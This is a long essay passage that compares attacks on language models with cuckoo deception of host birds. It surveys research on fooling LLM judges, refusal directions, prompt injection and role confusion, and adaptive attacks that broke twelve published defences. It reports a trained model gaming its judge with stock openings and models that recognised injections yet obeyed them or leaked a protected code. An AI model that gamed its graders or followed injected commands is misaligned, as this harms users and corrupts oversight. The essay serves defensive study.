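Developers also use language models to grade the answers of other models, both to compare systems and to supply rewards in training. A grader is meant to measure quality, but its only evidence is the text of the answer, which the party being graded writes. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested a "null model" that returned the same text whatever the question. It achieved a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares each answer with one from a reference system.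 The benchmark already corrected for judges' preference for long answers. The fixed text exploited a different cue by imitating the layout of the judge's instructions, a technique closely related to prompt injection.

A judge that is given the correct answer has a much easier task, since it only has to check for a match. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that such judges still often accepted a lone punctuation mark or a stock phrase that introduces a worked solution. They noticed the problem when a training run collapsed and the model being trained had stopped solving problems and was producing only these openings, which its judge rewarded. No outsider was involved, but anyone submitting work to the judge could have used the same trick. They nearly eliminated these false acceptances by training a judge on answers cut off after the opening and labelled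 wrong. Like the swapped examples in the role experiment, this fix removes a cue that somebody has already found.

### Refusal

A model's refusal can depend heavily on the first few words of its reply. In the 2024 paper *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues compared models before and after safety training and found that the training had mainly changed the first few tokens of replies to harmful requests. When they began the reply of a model without safety training with a few words of refusal, it tended to keep refusing and looked much safer. A safety-trained model often complied if its reply already began with agreement.

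The opening words of a reply are thus a cue for the rest of it. An outsider can set them directly when running an open model, or when a service lets users write the start of the reply. Otherwise, the outsider must find a request that makes the model begin by agreeing. Qi and colleagues also trained a model on replies that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal, which made it more resistant to several attacks of this kind.

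In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues compared the internal activity for harmful and harmless requests in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction on which refusal depended. Removing the activity along this direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding activity along it made the model refuse harmless ones. Outsiders can't write this direction themselves, as they can the start of a reply, and deleting it requires access to the model's internals. But input text can affect it, and Arditi and colleagues found that nonsense strings that worked as jailbreaks also suppressed it.

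*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) later found several independent directions that control refusal, so blocking attacks on one of them would not be enough. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that models represent the harmfulness of a request along a different direction from refusal. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place, so the model did not refuse requests it still represented as harmful.

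### Whether a probe shows what the model uses

A probe can show that a network contains some information, but not that the network acts on it. Part of the case for role confusion doesn't depend on probes. When Ye and colleagues changed the style of the forged reasoning, the success rate collapsed, so style affects success however the model represents it. It is less certain that style works by changing the role the network assigns to the text. Style might raise CoTness and make the model comply through separate routes.

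Ye and colleagues also report that success with forged reasoning rose from 9% to 90% as CoTness increased, over 626 attempts. Those attempts include both the original forgeries and the rephrased ones, so part of the rise is the same difference between the two versions counted again. The agent trials are stronger evidence because the command never changed and the regression controlled for the stated role, but they still show only a correlation in one model. The marker may also affect the network in ways the probes miss, since text can resemble a user's along the direction a probe measures while its marker changes activations in other directions.

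Researchers can test whether a signal matters by changing it and seeing what the model does. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this in *Readable Before Actionable*, using Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Their probe distinguished commands the user wanted carried out from commands in text the user only wanted summarised. Its AUROC was 0.92, meaning that it ranked a random example of one kind above a random example of the other 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It achieved this even when quotation marks, which went with one kind in training, went with the other in the test.

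Yu and colleagues then took pairs of requests that called for different tools and copied the activity along the role direction from one request to the other. In layers 8 to 16, this never changed the model's choice of tool, although role was already readable in those layers. In layers 18 to 22, it changed 82% to 98% of choices, while copying everything except that component changed only 4% to 7%. The direction therefore affects the choice of tool in the later layers, but it must also carry information about tools as well as role, because both requests in each pair were genuine user instructions.

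The result did not carry over to realistic attacks. In a simulated Slack workspace, injections succeeded 34.6% of the time, and adjusting the network's activity along the role direction barely changed that rate. Adjusting it along a direction that Yu and colleagues derived by comparing successful with failed attacks reduced the rate to 21.2%. Yu and colleagues defined role differently from Ye and colleagues and used smaller models, so their finding doesn't refute role confusion. It does show that a network can contain a clear role signal that doesn't determine whether an attack succeeds.

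Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared role probes with other internal measures on two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They adapted the probes to measure how much injected text resembled system text, and tested each measure on 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs per model. The role measure separated successful attacks from harmless inputs with an AUROC of 0.82 and 0.80 on the two models, but did less well with failed attacks (0.63 and 0.76), so it tracks something connected with success. A measure of how far the model's attention moves from the user's task to the injected text separated successful attacks better, at 0.95 and 0.89. Perceived role may influence where attention goes, but the study did not test this, because it only measured these signals and did not change them.

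### Perception or obedience

When a model obeys an injected command, it may have misidentified the command as its user's, or it may have identified the source correctly and obeyed anyway. Ye and colleagues argue that the model misidentifies the source. Their best evidence is that injected commands succeed even when supported by absurd reasons, which a model ought to reject if it treated them as a stranger's argument.

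Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, found evidence that a model's hidden states encode whether it has been exposed to an injection. They trained probes to tell whether the latest tool result in an agent's input contained an injection, regardless of whether the agent went on to obey it. In eight open models, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 on tasks, attacks and system instructions absent from their training. The probes also detected attacks that another language model had rewritten until they worked. Dong and colleagues examined 634 steps in Qwen3-8B where the probe had correctly flagged an injection. Gupta and Tembey report that in 47.0% of these steps, the model's written reasoning identified the risk but its next action did nothing to avoid it, and in another 30.9% the reasoning never mentioned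 the risk.

Dong and colleagues then inserted a short passage of reasoning about injections whenever the probe fired. The attack success rate fell from 47.2% to 2.9% in Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero in Qwen3.5-27B. The passage warned the models but did not change the role markers, so the models already had what they needed to resist. The researchers also asked each model to choose between paired statements about its situation, and looked for the statement whose probability best matched the probe's output. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was the statement that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. A model that had mistaken the injection for a user's message would be unlikely to favour that description, although the question itself may have prompted the model to look.

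Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, found that models internally registered conflicts between system and user instructions but did not consistently resolve them in favour of the system message. In an example from *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), a system message contained a secret code and forbade the model to reveal it. When the user asked the model to summarise its instructions, it noted the ban in its reasoning, then included the code in the summary.

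Both kinds of failure therefore occur, and which is more common probably depends on the attack. Forged reasoning seems to work mainly by misleading the model about where the text came from. With ordinary injections, many models notice that something is wrong but still follow the command. A model could also detect an injection but assign the command to the wrong role, and so give it a user's authority. A defence that makes role boundaries clearer won't help a model that already recognises the source of a command but obeys it anyway.

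### Larger models

Ye and colleagues measured role confusion only in models of 20 to 120 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work. Their forged-reasoning attack, unmodified, also worked on three models with more than 200 billion parameters: GLM-4.6 (92%), Kimi-K2-Instruct (84%) and MiniMax-M2 (74%). Size alone therefore did not protect models of that generation, but these results don't show that role confusion was the cause in the larger models.

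In their June 2026 essay, Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. They think these models have learned to discount reasoning that doesn't sound like their own, which would mean they still rely on style. If so, a better imitation might work, and the models might sometimes discount their own reasoning. Outsiders can't apply role probes to closed models, so this interpretation is based on what the models write.

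Dong and colleagues probed the internals of eight models, including two very large open ones, GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) and Kimi-K3 (2.8 trillion). The probes detected injections about as well in these two (0.95 and 0.98) as in a model with 2 billion parameters (0.98), so awareness of an injection does not seem to require scale. The models differed much more in how often they obeyed injections. Attacks succeeded on average 1.6% of the time against GLM-5.2, Kimi-K3 and Gemma-4-31B, and 13.6% against the other five. Gemma has only 31 billion parameters, so differences in training may matter more than size. In the three resistant models, the statement that best matched the probe's output concerned the risk that an injection was influencing the model's next action, whereas in the other five it described the suspicious text. Dong and colleagues suggest that models resist attacks better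 when they connect the warning signal to their plans, though with only eight models this remains a hypothesis.

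## How attackers find and use a cue

An outsider can fake a cue by matching the genuine one, which is mimicry, or by exaggerating it, which produces a supernormal stimulus. In mimicry, a cuckoo egg can have the same background colour and speckling as the host's own eggs, and planted text can read just like a message from an agent's user. The forged reasoning that registered more strongly than a language model's own may be a supernormal stimulus. The zoologist Niko Tinbergen made supernormal stimuli famous with herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. The chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head.

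Adult gulls make a similar mistake with eggs. In an experiment described by Davies (1999) in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, herring gulls preferred a model egg to one of their own if the model was slightly larger and more finely speckled. Cuckoo eggs tend to differ from their hosts' eggs in the same two ways, so Davies doubts that the arms race must always lead to a perfect match.

A receiver could resist exaggerated cues by rejecting any above the normal range. It has usually had no reason to develop such a limit, though, because the genuine thing never exceeded that range during the receiver's evolution or training.

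### The cuckoo chick's call

Reed warblers will feed any chick in their nest, so a young cuckoo doesn't have to resemble a warbler to be fed, but it does have trouble getting enough food. A single cuckoo grows at about the same rate as four young reed warblers together, according to *How selfish is a cuckoo chick?* (1999). Warbler parents adjust how much food they bring to the begging they see and hear from the whole nest, and a cuckoo that has thrown out its nestmates has only one mouth to show them.

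In 1998, Davies, Kilner and Noble tested why reed warblers bring a cuckoo chick more food than a single chick of their own. They replaced each warbler brood with one blackbird or song thrush chick about the size of a cuckoo chick. The parents brought it less food than they bring a cuckoo, and about as much as they bring a single young warbler, so size alone could not explain the extra food. The chicks' calls suggested another explanation. A cuckoo chick called 5.6 times a second, compared with about 3.6 times for a whole warbler brood, about once for a blackbird or thrush chick, and about 0.3 times for a single warbler chick.

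The researchers then put a loudspeaker beside the blackbird or thrush chick. When it played a cuckoo's calls, the parents fed the chick as much as they would a cuckoo, and recordings of a warbler brood had the same effect. To check that the warblers were not responding to just any extra calls, the researchers also played recordings at nests with normal broods. The calls of one warbler chick made no difference, but the calls of a cuckoo or a whole brood led the parents to bring more food.

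Davies describes the call as vocal mimicry of a brood, but Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation*, conclude that the cuckoo succeeds by exploiting how its hosts perceive begging, rather than by mimicking a brood's signals. They found that warbler parents combine what they see with what they hear, and that the two signals together reflect the chicks' needs more accurately than either does alone. The cuckoo's single mouth is a weak visual signal, but its exaggerated calling raises the parents' response to the level for a normal brood. Both descriptions fit the observations, because the call sounds like a brood's but no brood of warblers combines that much calling with one mouth.

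If a receiver adds up several cues, an outsider who can't fake one of them can compensate by exaggerating another. A cuckoo chick has only one mouth to show, so it calls more to get a warbler to feed it. The warbler could detect the cuckoo by checking whether the amount of calling matched the number of mouths. Language models may have a similar weakness if they weigh style together with role markers, which an attacker can't fake.

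Despite its exaggerated calls, the cuckoo gets only about as much food as an average brood. Its foster parents can work harder for a short time when researchers give them extra chicks, but Davies suggests that a cuckoo may gain nothing by driving them to a pace they can't sustain. The warblers' own chicks have less to gain from such rapid calling, because each would do the extra calling itself but share the extra food with its siblings.

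The cuckoo chick's red mouth looks striking to people but seems to matter less to the host parents. In *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo (Cuculus canorus)*, Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999) reddened the mouths of young robins, dunnocks and reed warblers, and the parents gave them no more food than other chicks. *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos* objects that earlier experiments on mouth colour did not consider how the colours look to birds. People can easily misidentify the cue that a deception depends on, including when the target is a model.

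### False mouths

Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo chicks make up for missing nestmates with a visual display. The chick has a patch of yellow skin at the bend of each wing, very similar in colour to the inside of its mouth. In *Yellow wing-patch of a nestling Horsfield's hawk cuckoo Cuculus fugax induces miscognition*, Tanaka, Morimoto and Ueda (2005) observed that the chick raised and shook a wing almost every time a foster parent brought food. They also saw parents try to put food on the patch instead of in the chick's mouth.

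Tanaka and Ueda (2005), in *Horsfield's Hawk-Cuckoo Nestlings Simulate Multiple Gapes for Begging*, painted the patches black to test whether they brought in more food. The chicks then received less, according to Live Science's *Murder and Deceit*, which adds that the patches don't look much like open mouths but that the nest is fairly dark. A fake therefore only needs to be good enough to fool the receiver in the conditions where the receiver sees it. The display combines mimicry with exaggeration, since each patch roughly imitates a mouth and the patches together exaggerate the number of mouths.

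In *Signal exploitation by parasitic young in birds* (2005), Tanaka and Ueda distinguish exploiting the signals that host parents and chicks already use to communicate from exploiting the host's other sensory responses. Attacks on language models seem to include both. Text that imitates a user exploits a signal the model relies on in normal use, while nonsense strings that suppress refusal exploit a response that has no role in ordinary conversation.

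### Signals evolved against artificial networks

Two studies connect animal deception with machine learning by simulating the evolution of signals using artificial neural networks. In *The evolution of exploitation and honesty in animal communication*, Krakauer and Johnstone (1995) simulated signallers and receivers with conflicting interests. When producing signals reduced the signallers' fitness, receivers obtained some honest information, but signallers could still gain for a while by exploiting the receivers' biases. Receivers soon lost any bias that signallers exploited, but selection and chance kept creating new ones. When producing signals did not reduce fitness, selection could not keep the signals honest, and receivers evolved to ignore them, which left signallers less to exploit.

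The simulation supports the idea that exploitation can continue indefinitely even if each trick soon stops working. It also suggests that exploitation depends on signals being useful enough for receivers to keep responding to them. Text takes almost no effort to write, but a language model can't protect itself by ignoring text altogether. Dawkins and Guilford (1995), in *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?*, argued that the simple networks used to explain animal signals have too few units and connections to capture how real visual systems work. Krakauer and Johnstone's result is therefore better evidence of what can happen than of what happens in a particular species.

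Laan and de Polavieja (2018), in *Sensory cheating*, used a larger network and natural images. Some animals judge an opponent's size before deciding whether to fight, so an animal that looks bigger than it is may win without a fight. To study this, they placed a model bird in 40,000 small pictures of natural scenes, varying its size, position and angle, and trained a four-layer network to estimate the bird's size. They changed the pattern on the bird's body step by step, each time in the direction that most increased the network's estimate. They averaged over many backgrounds and orientations so that the pattern would not depend on any one picture.

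The birds developed stronger edges, darker centres and colours absent from the training pictures. Laan and de Polavieja did this for a small, a medium and a large bird, and the network judged all three to be considerably larger than before. It still ranked them in the right order, perhaps because a larger bird has more surface for the deceptive pattern.

Patterns developed against one network usually also worked on four others trained separately, and on one whose units used a different mathematical function. The patterns did not work on a network that had barely begun training, which suggests that the vulnerability comes from what networks learn. Laan and de Polavieja think bright colours work because neither training nor evolution requires a visual system to judge correctly what it never encounters. They suggest that the bright colours of male guppies might partly exploit females in the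 same way, though they did not test this.

The evidence that size signals stay honest is weaker. All three birds had the same number of steps to improve their patterns, so the study doesn't show that a large bird with no deceptive pattern would still look bigger than a small bird with one. A correct ranking also doesn't help a receiver that uses a fixed threshold, such as retreating from any opponent that looks bigger than itself. The network never changed in response to the deception, whereas real receivers can evolve. Each step also used an exact calculation of how every pixel affected the network's estimate, which natural selection cannot provide.

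### Search with feedback

An attacker can find an effective cue without understanding how a model works, just as a cuckoo can without understanding how warblers perceive begging. Both cues can come from a process that produces variants, scores them and keeps the better ones. In natural selection, mutation and the mixing of parents' genes produce the variants, and the score is the number of surviving offspring. Cuckoos with more effective calls leave more descendants, so their calls become more common.

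Some cuckoos can also adapt within one lifetime. Newly hatched Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos sound like the chicks of their usual host, the superb fairy-wren. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* reports that when researchers moved such chicks to the nests of another species, the buff-rumped thornbill, the pitch range and length of their calls changed over the following days until they closely resembled those of young thornbills. Cuckoo chicks evict the host's young and so have none to imitate, but they may have kept the calls that brought more food.

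In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe most successful attacks on language models as a four-step loop: propose candidate texts, score them, select the best, and update the method of proposing more. They tried four versions of this loop, which need different kinds of access to the target.

| Method | Source of new candidates | What the attacker must observe |
|---|---|---|
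| Natural selection | Mutation and the mixing of genes | Nothing, since survival and reproduction supply the score |
| Gradients | A calculation of which changes in wording should raise the score most | The model's internal numbers |
| Reinforcement learning | An attacking model that earns rewards for better attempts | The target's replies, from which the attacker can calculate a score |
| Evolutionary search | A language model that rewrites promising earlier attempts | The target's replies, and preferably a detector's confidence |
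| People | Experience and imagination | The target's replies, and preferably an agent's steps |

Gradients, which Laan and de Polavieja used on their birds, work well on images because a pixel can change by a tiny amount. Text is made of discrete tokens, so the attacker has to calculate a direction in the model's internal numbers and then find the nearest real tokens. Small changes in wording can also have large, unpredictable effects. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient methods unreliable for language models and used them against only one defence.

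In their reinforcement learning attack, Nasr and colleagues let an attacking model make five attempts per session. After each attempt, the model saw the target's reply and a score, and could revise its text in response. They ran 32 sessions for each attack task and adjusted the attacking model to make the more successful behaviour more likely. In their evolutionary search, one language model proposed variants, another criticised and scored them, and a database kept the promising ones. The proposing model could reason about why an attempt had failed, so its variants were less random than mutations.

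The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. In each of 40 challenges, they tried to make an agent carry out an unwanted action by writing text that it would receive as a tool result. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked. Participants eventually beat every challenge. On a selected subset, evolutionary search succeeded in 69% of cases and the people collectively in 100%. This compares hundreds of people with one algorithm, so it doesn't show that a typical person is a better attacker than the algorithm.

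The score that guides a search is usually another proxy. If an automated judge decides whether an attack has worked, the search may find text that the judge counts as a success even though the target did not misbehave. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the apparently successful attacks by hand.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues ran these searches against 12 published defences, whose originally reported attack success rates were mostly near zero. The original tests had typically used a fixed collection of known attacks or a standard attack algorithm not designed for the defence being tested. Adaptive attacks, which are revised to suit each defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

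Three of the defences change the text around a request. Two are meant to keep an agent on its user's task, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. A benchmark's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but evolutionary search succeeded against both defences more than 95% of the time. The third defence adds a passage that an algorithm has optimised to block jailbreaks. Gradient attacks beat it 96% of the time, and reinforcement learning attacks beat it 98% of the time.

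Another three defences train the model on examples of attacks. Against one of them, MetaSecAlign, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning succeeded against the other two defences every time. In most attempts, the attacking model imitated instructions from the system role, so this training had not stopped the models from treating text in an authoritative style as authoritative.

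Four defences use a separate detector to screen the text. Searches given the detector's confidence score succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. Many of the successful texts were not obviously harmful or meant to override the user, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked many harmless texts.

The last two defences depend on a check that attackers are not supposed to know about. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless task. If the agent issues the same tool command both times, the command probably came from the outside material and not from the user. Evolutionary search got past this check 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked and 76% of the time when the attacker had no information about it, so secrecy gave some protection. Reinforcement learning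 got past the other defence, Data Sentinel, in every case.

These percentages don't rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different tests for different defences. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not measure how much effort each attack required. A defence that fails against thousands of guided attempts may still stop an attacker who makes only a few. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

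### One attempt or fifteen

The benchmark in *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measures how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts. Each of its 21 scenarios gives the defending model a task and defines a failure, such as revealing a protected password or approving a paper because of a forged reviewer score. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in every combination. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the defender's earlier replies, but the defender started afresh each round.

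In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% of the time against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, the rates had risen to 7.9% for Opus, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini, and they were still rising when the attempts ran out. Testing only the first attempt would have made all three models look almost completely secure.

Repetition alone could explain much of this rise. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker making 15 attempts would succeed at least once about 14% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment on three scenarios, giving only some attackers a record of their earlier attempts and the replies. Success depended on this feedback, at least in these scenarios. With up to 15 attempts each, attackers with the record won 13 of 36 contests, and those without it won none.

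Memory can also help the defender. In another test on three scenarios, attacks succeeded in 57.4% of contests when the defender started afresh each time and in 31.5% when it remembered earlier rounds. An attacker who can open a new session would avoid this disadvantage, unless the operator links the sessions.

The benchmark probably misses some weaknesses. Most pairings had only five contests per scenario, the models had no working tools, and an attacking model may refuse to try some strategies a person would use.

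### A trained opponent at Go

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, used reinforcement learning to train an opponent that beat the Go program KataGo. The opponent won without playing Go well, mainly by leading KataGo to form a ring of stones that the opponent could surround. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones.

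KataGo had become strong mainly by playing against itself, and those games did little to train it to handle these positions. The trained opponent searched specifically for positions that KataGo misjudged. This search took a lot of computation, but human experts could then learn the resulting strategy and use it without a computer's help to beat KataGo and other superhuman programs consistently.

Defenders responded by training KataGo against the attack, but Wang and colleagues found that the underlying weakness remained. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the problem positions, repeated rounds of training against new opponents, and a different kind of network. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained opponent. Most of the reliable attacks were new versions of the ring strategy.

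### Why attacks transfer

An attack transfers if it works on a model other than the one it was developed on. Transfer helps an attacker who has limited access to a closed model. They can search for attacks on an open model, using its internals and making as many attempts as they like, and then try only the best results on the closed model, whose operator might notice repeated failures.

An attack developed against one model is likely to work on another if both have learned to rely on the same cue, as image networks do when they learn the same fragile patterns from the same data. Language models from different developers also train on similar data for similar purposes, which may be why forged reasoning worked on several of them without changes.

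Jain and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between models by replaying 62 successful series of attack texts, each three times against all three models. The series worked in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally succeeded against, but in only 11.8% against the other two. The first rate was below 100% because a model can respond differently to the same text.

Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but attacks developed against Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. One explanation for the difference is that the models had different weaknesses. In a larger set of contests on two scenarios, attackers got Opus to reveal a secret in 30 of 60, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. False claims of authority beat Gemini in 26 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in one and Opus in none.

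In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) tested whether the common cuckoo's begging calls also work on barn swallows, which it rarely parasitises. Over three breeding seasons in north-eastern China, they played recordings for an hour at a time beside nests with young swallows. Both males and females fed their chicks less often when they heard cuckoos raised by oriental reed warblers, although the researchers had expected them to bring more food. Males also fed less in response to a cuckoo raised by swallows, but the researchers had a recording of only one such chick. The cuckoo recordings were also somewhat quieter than those of young swallows.

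Other begging calls work on more species. Tian and colleagues cite an experiment in which the calls of young shiny cowbirds, a South American brood parasite, increased feeding both by house wrens, which are hosts, and by great tits, which are not. An exaggerated cue may exploit a response that many species share or one particular to the usual host. A defender can't assume that an attack will succeed or fail on other models, even similar ones, because it did so on one.

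### Searching before an attacker does

Developers can run the same kind of search on their own models before release. They have some advantages over outsiders, including full access to the model's internals and as many attempts as their resources allow. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers exactly how the defences work, because a real attacker may find out. They also advise researchers who propose a defence to spend time trying to break it themselves, since they are often best placed to find its weaknesses.

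Using more than one attacker helps. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful texts as the best of them did alone, though this took three times as many contests. Testing the whole system also matters, because a model's security depends partly on the software around it. In a competition where every entry used the same model, gpt-oss-20b, attack success varied by 26.5 percentage points depending on the team's defensive software.

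Developers can then train the model on the attacks they find. Nasr and colleagues argue that a fixed collection of attacks is not enough, since a model may learn to resist those examples without learning to resist new ones. In research on image networks, meaningful robustness has come from searching for new attacks on the current version of the model throughout training. Even then, the model is protected only against the kinds of attack used in the search. In the Go experiments, repeated rounds of training still left versions of the same weakness for the next opponent to find.

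Developers also need to repeat the search after each fix. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defenders' instructions, telling them to trust the main task over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. Forged reviewers' scores fell from 13 successes in 45 contests to none, but attempts to extract a password succeeded in 18 of 45 both before and after. Developers who tested the change only on forged scores would have thought it stopped every attack.

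## Recognising fakes, and what recognition costs

A useful defence has to tell fakes from the genuine thing. A bird could get rid of every cuckoo egg by throwing out all the eggs in its nest, but it would lose its own. Similarly, a language model could resist every attack by refusing every request, but it would be useless. A defence that tries to tell the difference will make acceptance errors, where it lets a fake through, and rejection errors, where it turns the genuine thing away. If fakes and genuine cases look alike, a stricter defender makes fewer acceptance errors but more rejection errors.

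### The acceptance threshold

In 1989 the biologist Kern Reeve published models of how animals should balance these errors. In the models, an animal compares what it perceives with an internal template, such as a memory of its own eggs, and rejects anything that differs from the template by more than a certain amount, called its acceptance threshold. The best threshold depends on how often the animal meets fakes and how much harm each kind of error does.

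Let p be the share of fakes among the things a defender has to judge, B the cost of accepting a fake, and C the cost of rejecting something genuine. The defender observes a cue x, which has probability f(x) in a fake and g(x) in the genuine thing. The expected losses are in proportion to:

accepting: p · f(x) · B
rejecting: (1 − p) · g(x) · C

Rejecting is better when accepting would lose more, which means when

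f(x) / g(x) > (1 − p)C / (pB)

The left side is how many times more likely the cue is to come from a fake than from the genuine thing, and the right side is the threshold. In an invented example, a host loses four chicks if it accepts a cuckoo egg (B = 4) and one chick if it throws out one of its own eggs (C = 1).

| Share of nests with a cuckoo egg | Reject if the egg's appearance is this many times likelier for a cuckoo egg |
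|---|---|
| 1% | 24.75 |
| 5% | 4.75 |
| 20% | 1 |
| 30% | 0.58 |

In every row, the bird should reject an egg once the chance that it is a cuckoo's exceeds C/(B + C), or 20%. The rarer cuckoos are, the stronger the evidence it needs to reject an egg, so when they are rare it should keep even a fairly suspicious one. At a cuckoo rate of 30%, it should throw out some eggs that look slightly more like its own than like a cuckoo's.

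Scharf, Suarez and colleagues (2020), in *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models*, reviewed 361 papers that cite Reeve's models. Only 45 used them to make a prediction. Of these, 79.5% found what the models predicted, 11.4% found it in part and 9.1% did not. Honeybees, for example, accepted more bees from other colonies when nectar was plentiful and robbery did them less harm. In one exception, paper wasps should have become stricter when their nests contained a parasitic wasp, but they made more errors of both kinds, possibly because the parasite interferes with their ability to recognise nestmates. Reeve co-wrote the review, and most of the 45 papers tested just one of the six models, so the support is narrower than the percentages suggest.

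Some hosts also use a simpler rule than comparing an egg with their own. *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems* (Ruiz-Raya and Soler, 2020) describes experiments in which several thrushes rejected foreign eggs that were browner than their own but tended to accept eggs that were equally different in the blue-green direction. Brownness may be a good guide to the foreign eggs a thrush is likely to meet, but it is still a proxy, and a thrush that relies on it could accept a parasite's egg that is bluer than its own.

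### Mistakes at the nest

Reed warblers' eggs vary within a clutch, which makes a well-matched cuckoo egg hard to pick out. In 1996, Davies, Brooke and Kacelnik calculated whether the warblers benefit from trying. In Davies's account, the calculation starts with a clutch of four eggs. A cuckoo replaces one of them with its own, and if its chick hatches, the warblers lose the other three.

When warblers try to reject a well-matched cuckoo egg, they remove the wrong egg 30% of the time and raise only a cuckoo. The other 70% of the time they remove the cuckoo's egg but crack an average of 0.5 of their own, which leaves 2.5. The average across both outcomes is 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 of their own eggs. For nests without a cuckoo egg, Davies and colleagues assume that the same 30% of birds make a mistake and lose 1.2 of their 4 eggs. The average is then (0.7 × 4) + (0.3 × 2.8) = 3.64.

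| | Nest with a cuckoo egg | Nest without one |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every egg | 0 | 4 |
| Try to reject | 1.75 | 3.64 |

If a share p of nests contains a cuckoo egg, a warbler that tries to reject gains 1.75p and loses 0.36(1 − p) on average. The two are equal when p is about 17% (Davies rounds 3.64 to 3.6 and gets 19%). Below that level, a warbler does better to accept every egg, even a cuckoo's.

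Cuckoos parasitised 22% of reed warbler nests at the researchers' fenland sites in 1985 and 9% in 1986, compared with an average of 6% across Britain. As the calculation suggests, the warblers accepted 97% of well-matched model eggs and 81% of real cuckoo eggs. When the researchers put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, rejection rose to 56%. Seeing a cuckoo gives a warbler good reason to think its nest is at risk, but doesn't prove that there is a cuckoo egg in it, because cuckoos also visit nests without laying.

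The break-even point depends heavily on how often warblers make mistakes when there is no cuckoo egg. *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* calculates the error rate at which accepting and rejecting are equally good for the warbler. With the figures above, cutting the error rate in unparasitised nests from 30% to 10% would lower the break-even point to about 6%, the British average. The warblers' tolerance of cuckoo eggs therefore makes sense only if being stricter would lead them to damage many normal clutches.

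Even a host that recognises a foreign egg may leave it in the nest. In *Could a Factor That Does Not Affect Egg Recognition Influence the Decision* (2015), Ruiz-Raya, Soler and colleagues put red-painted eggs of equal size but light, normal or heavy weight into blackbirds' nests. When the birds first returned, they pecked at all three kinds about equally often, and much more than birds in undisturbed nests pecked at their own eggs, which suggests that they had noticed all three. Within two hours they had thrown out roughly a third of the light and normal eggs but none of the heavy ones, and after five days only 21.4% of the heavy eggs were gone. The blackbirds could lift a heavy egg, so they were probably unwilling to take the extra trouble or risk. No blackbird lost or cracked an egg of its own in the nine filmed ejections, so the loss that reed warblers suffer is not universal.

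A second defence can also interfere with recognising foreign eggs. Green-backed tits cover their eggs with nest material while they are still laying, probably to hide them from predators. *Divergent Egg‐Rejection Strategies Between Laying and Incubation Periods in the Green‐Backed Tit* reports an experiment on 16 nests in which the tits accepted every foreign egg during this period, when they could not see it. After uncovering the clutch to incubate it, they rejected 93.8% of foreign eggs.

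Parasites can punish hosts that reject them. Ruiz-Raya and Soler describe how great spotted cuckoos destroy the clutches of magpies that have thrown out a cuckoo egg, and how those magpies then accept more cuckoo eggs. The formula above assumes no punishment for rejecting a fake. If there is a punishment K, the benefit of rejecting falls from B to B − K, and the threshold rises.

### Learning what a fake looks like

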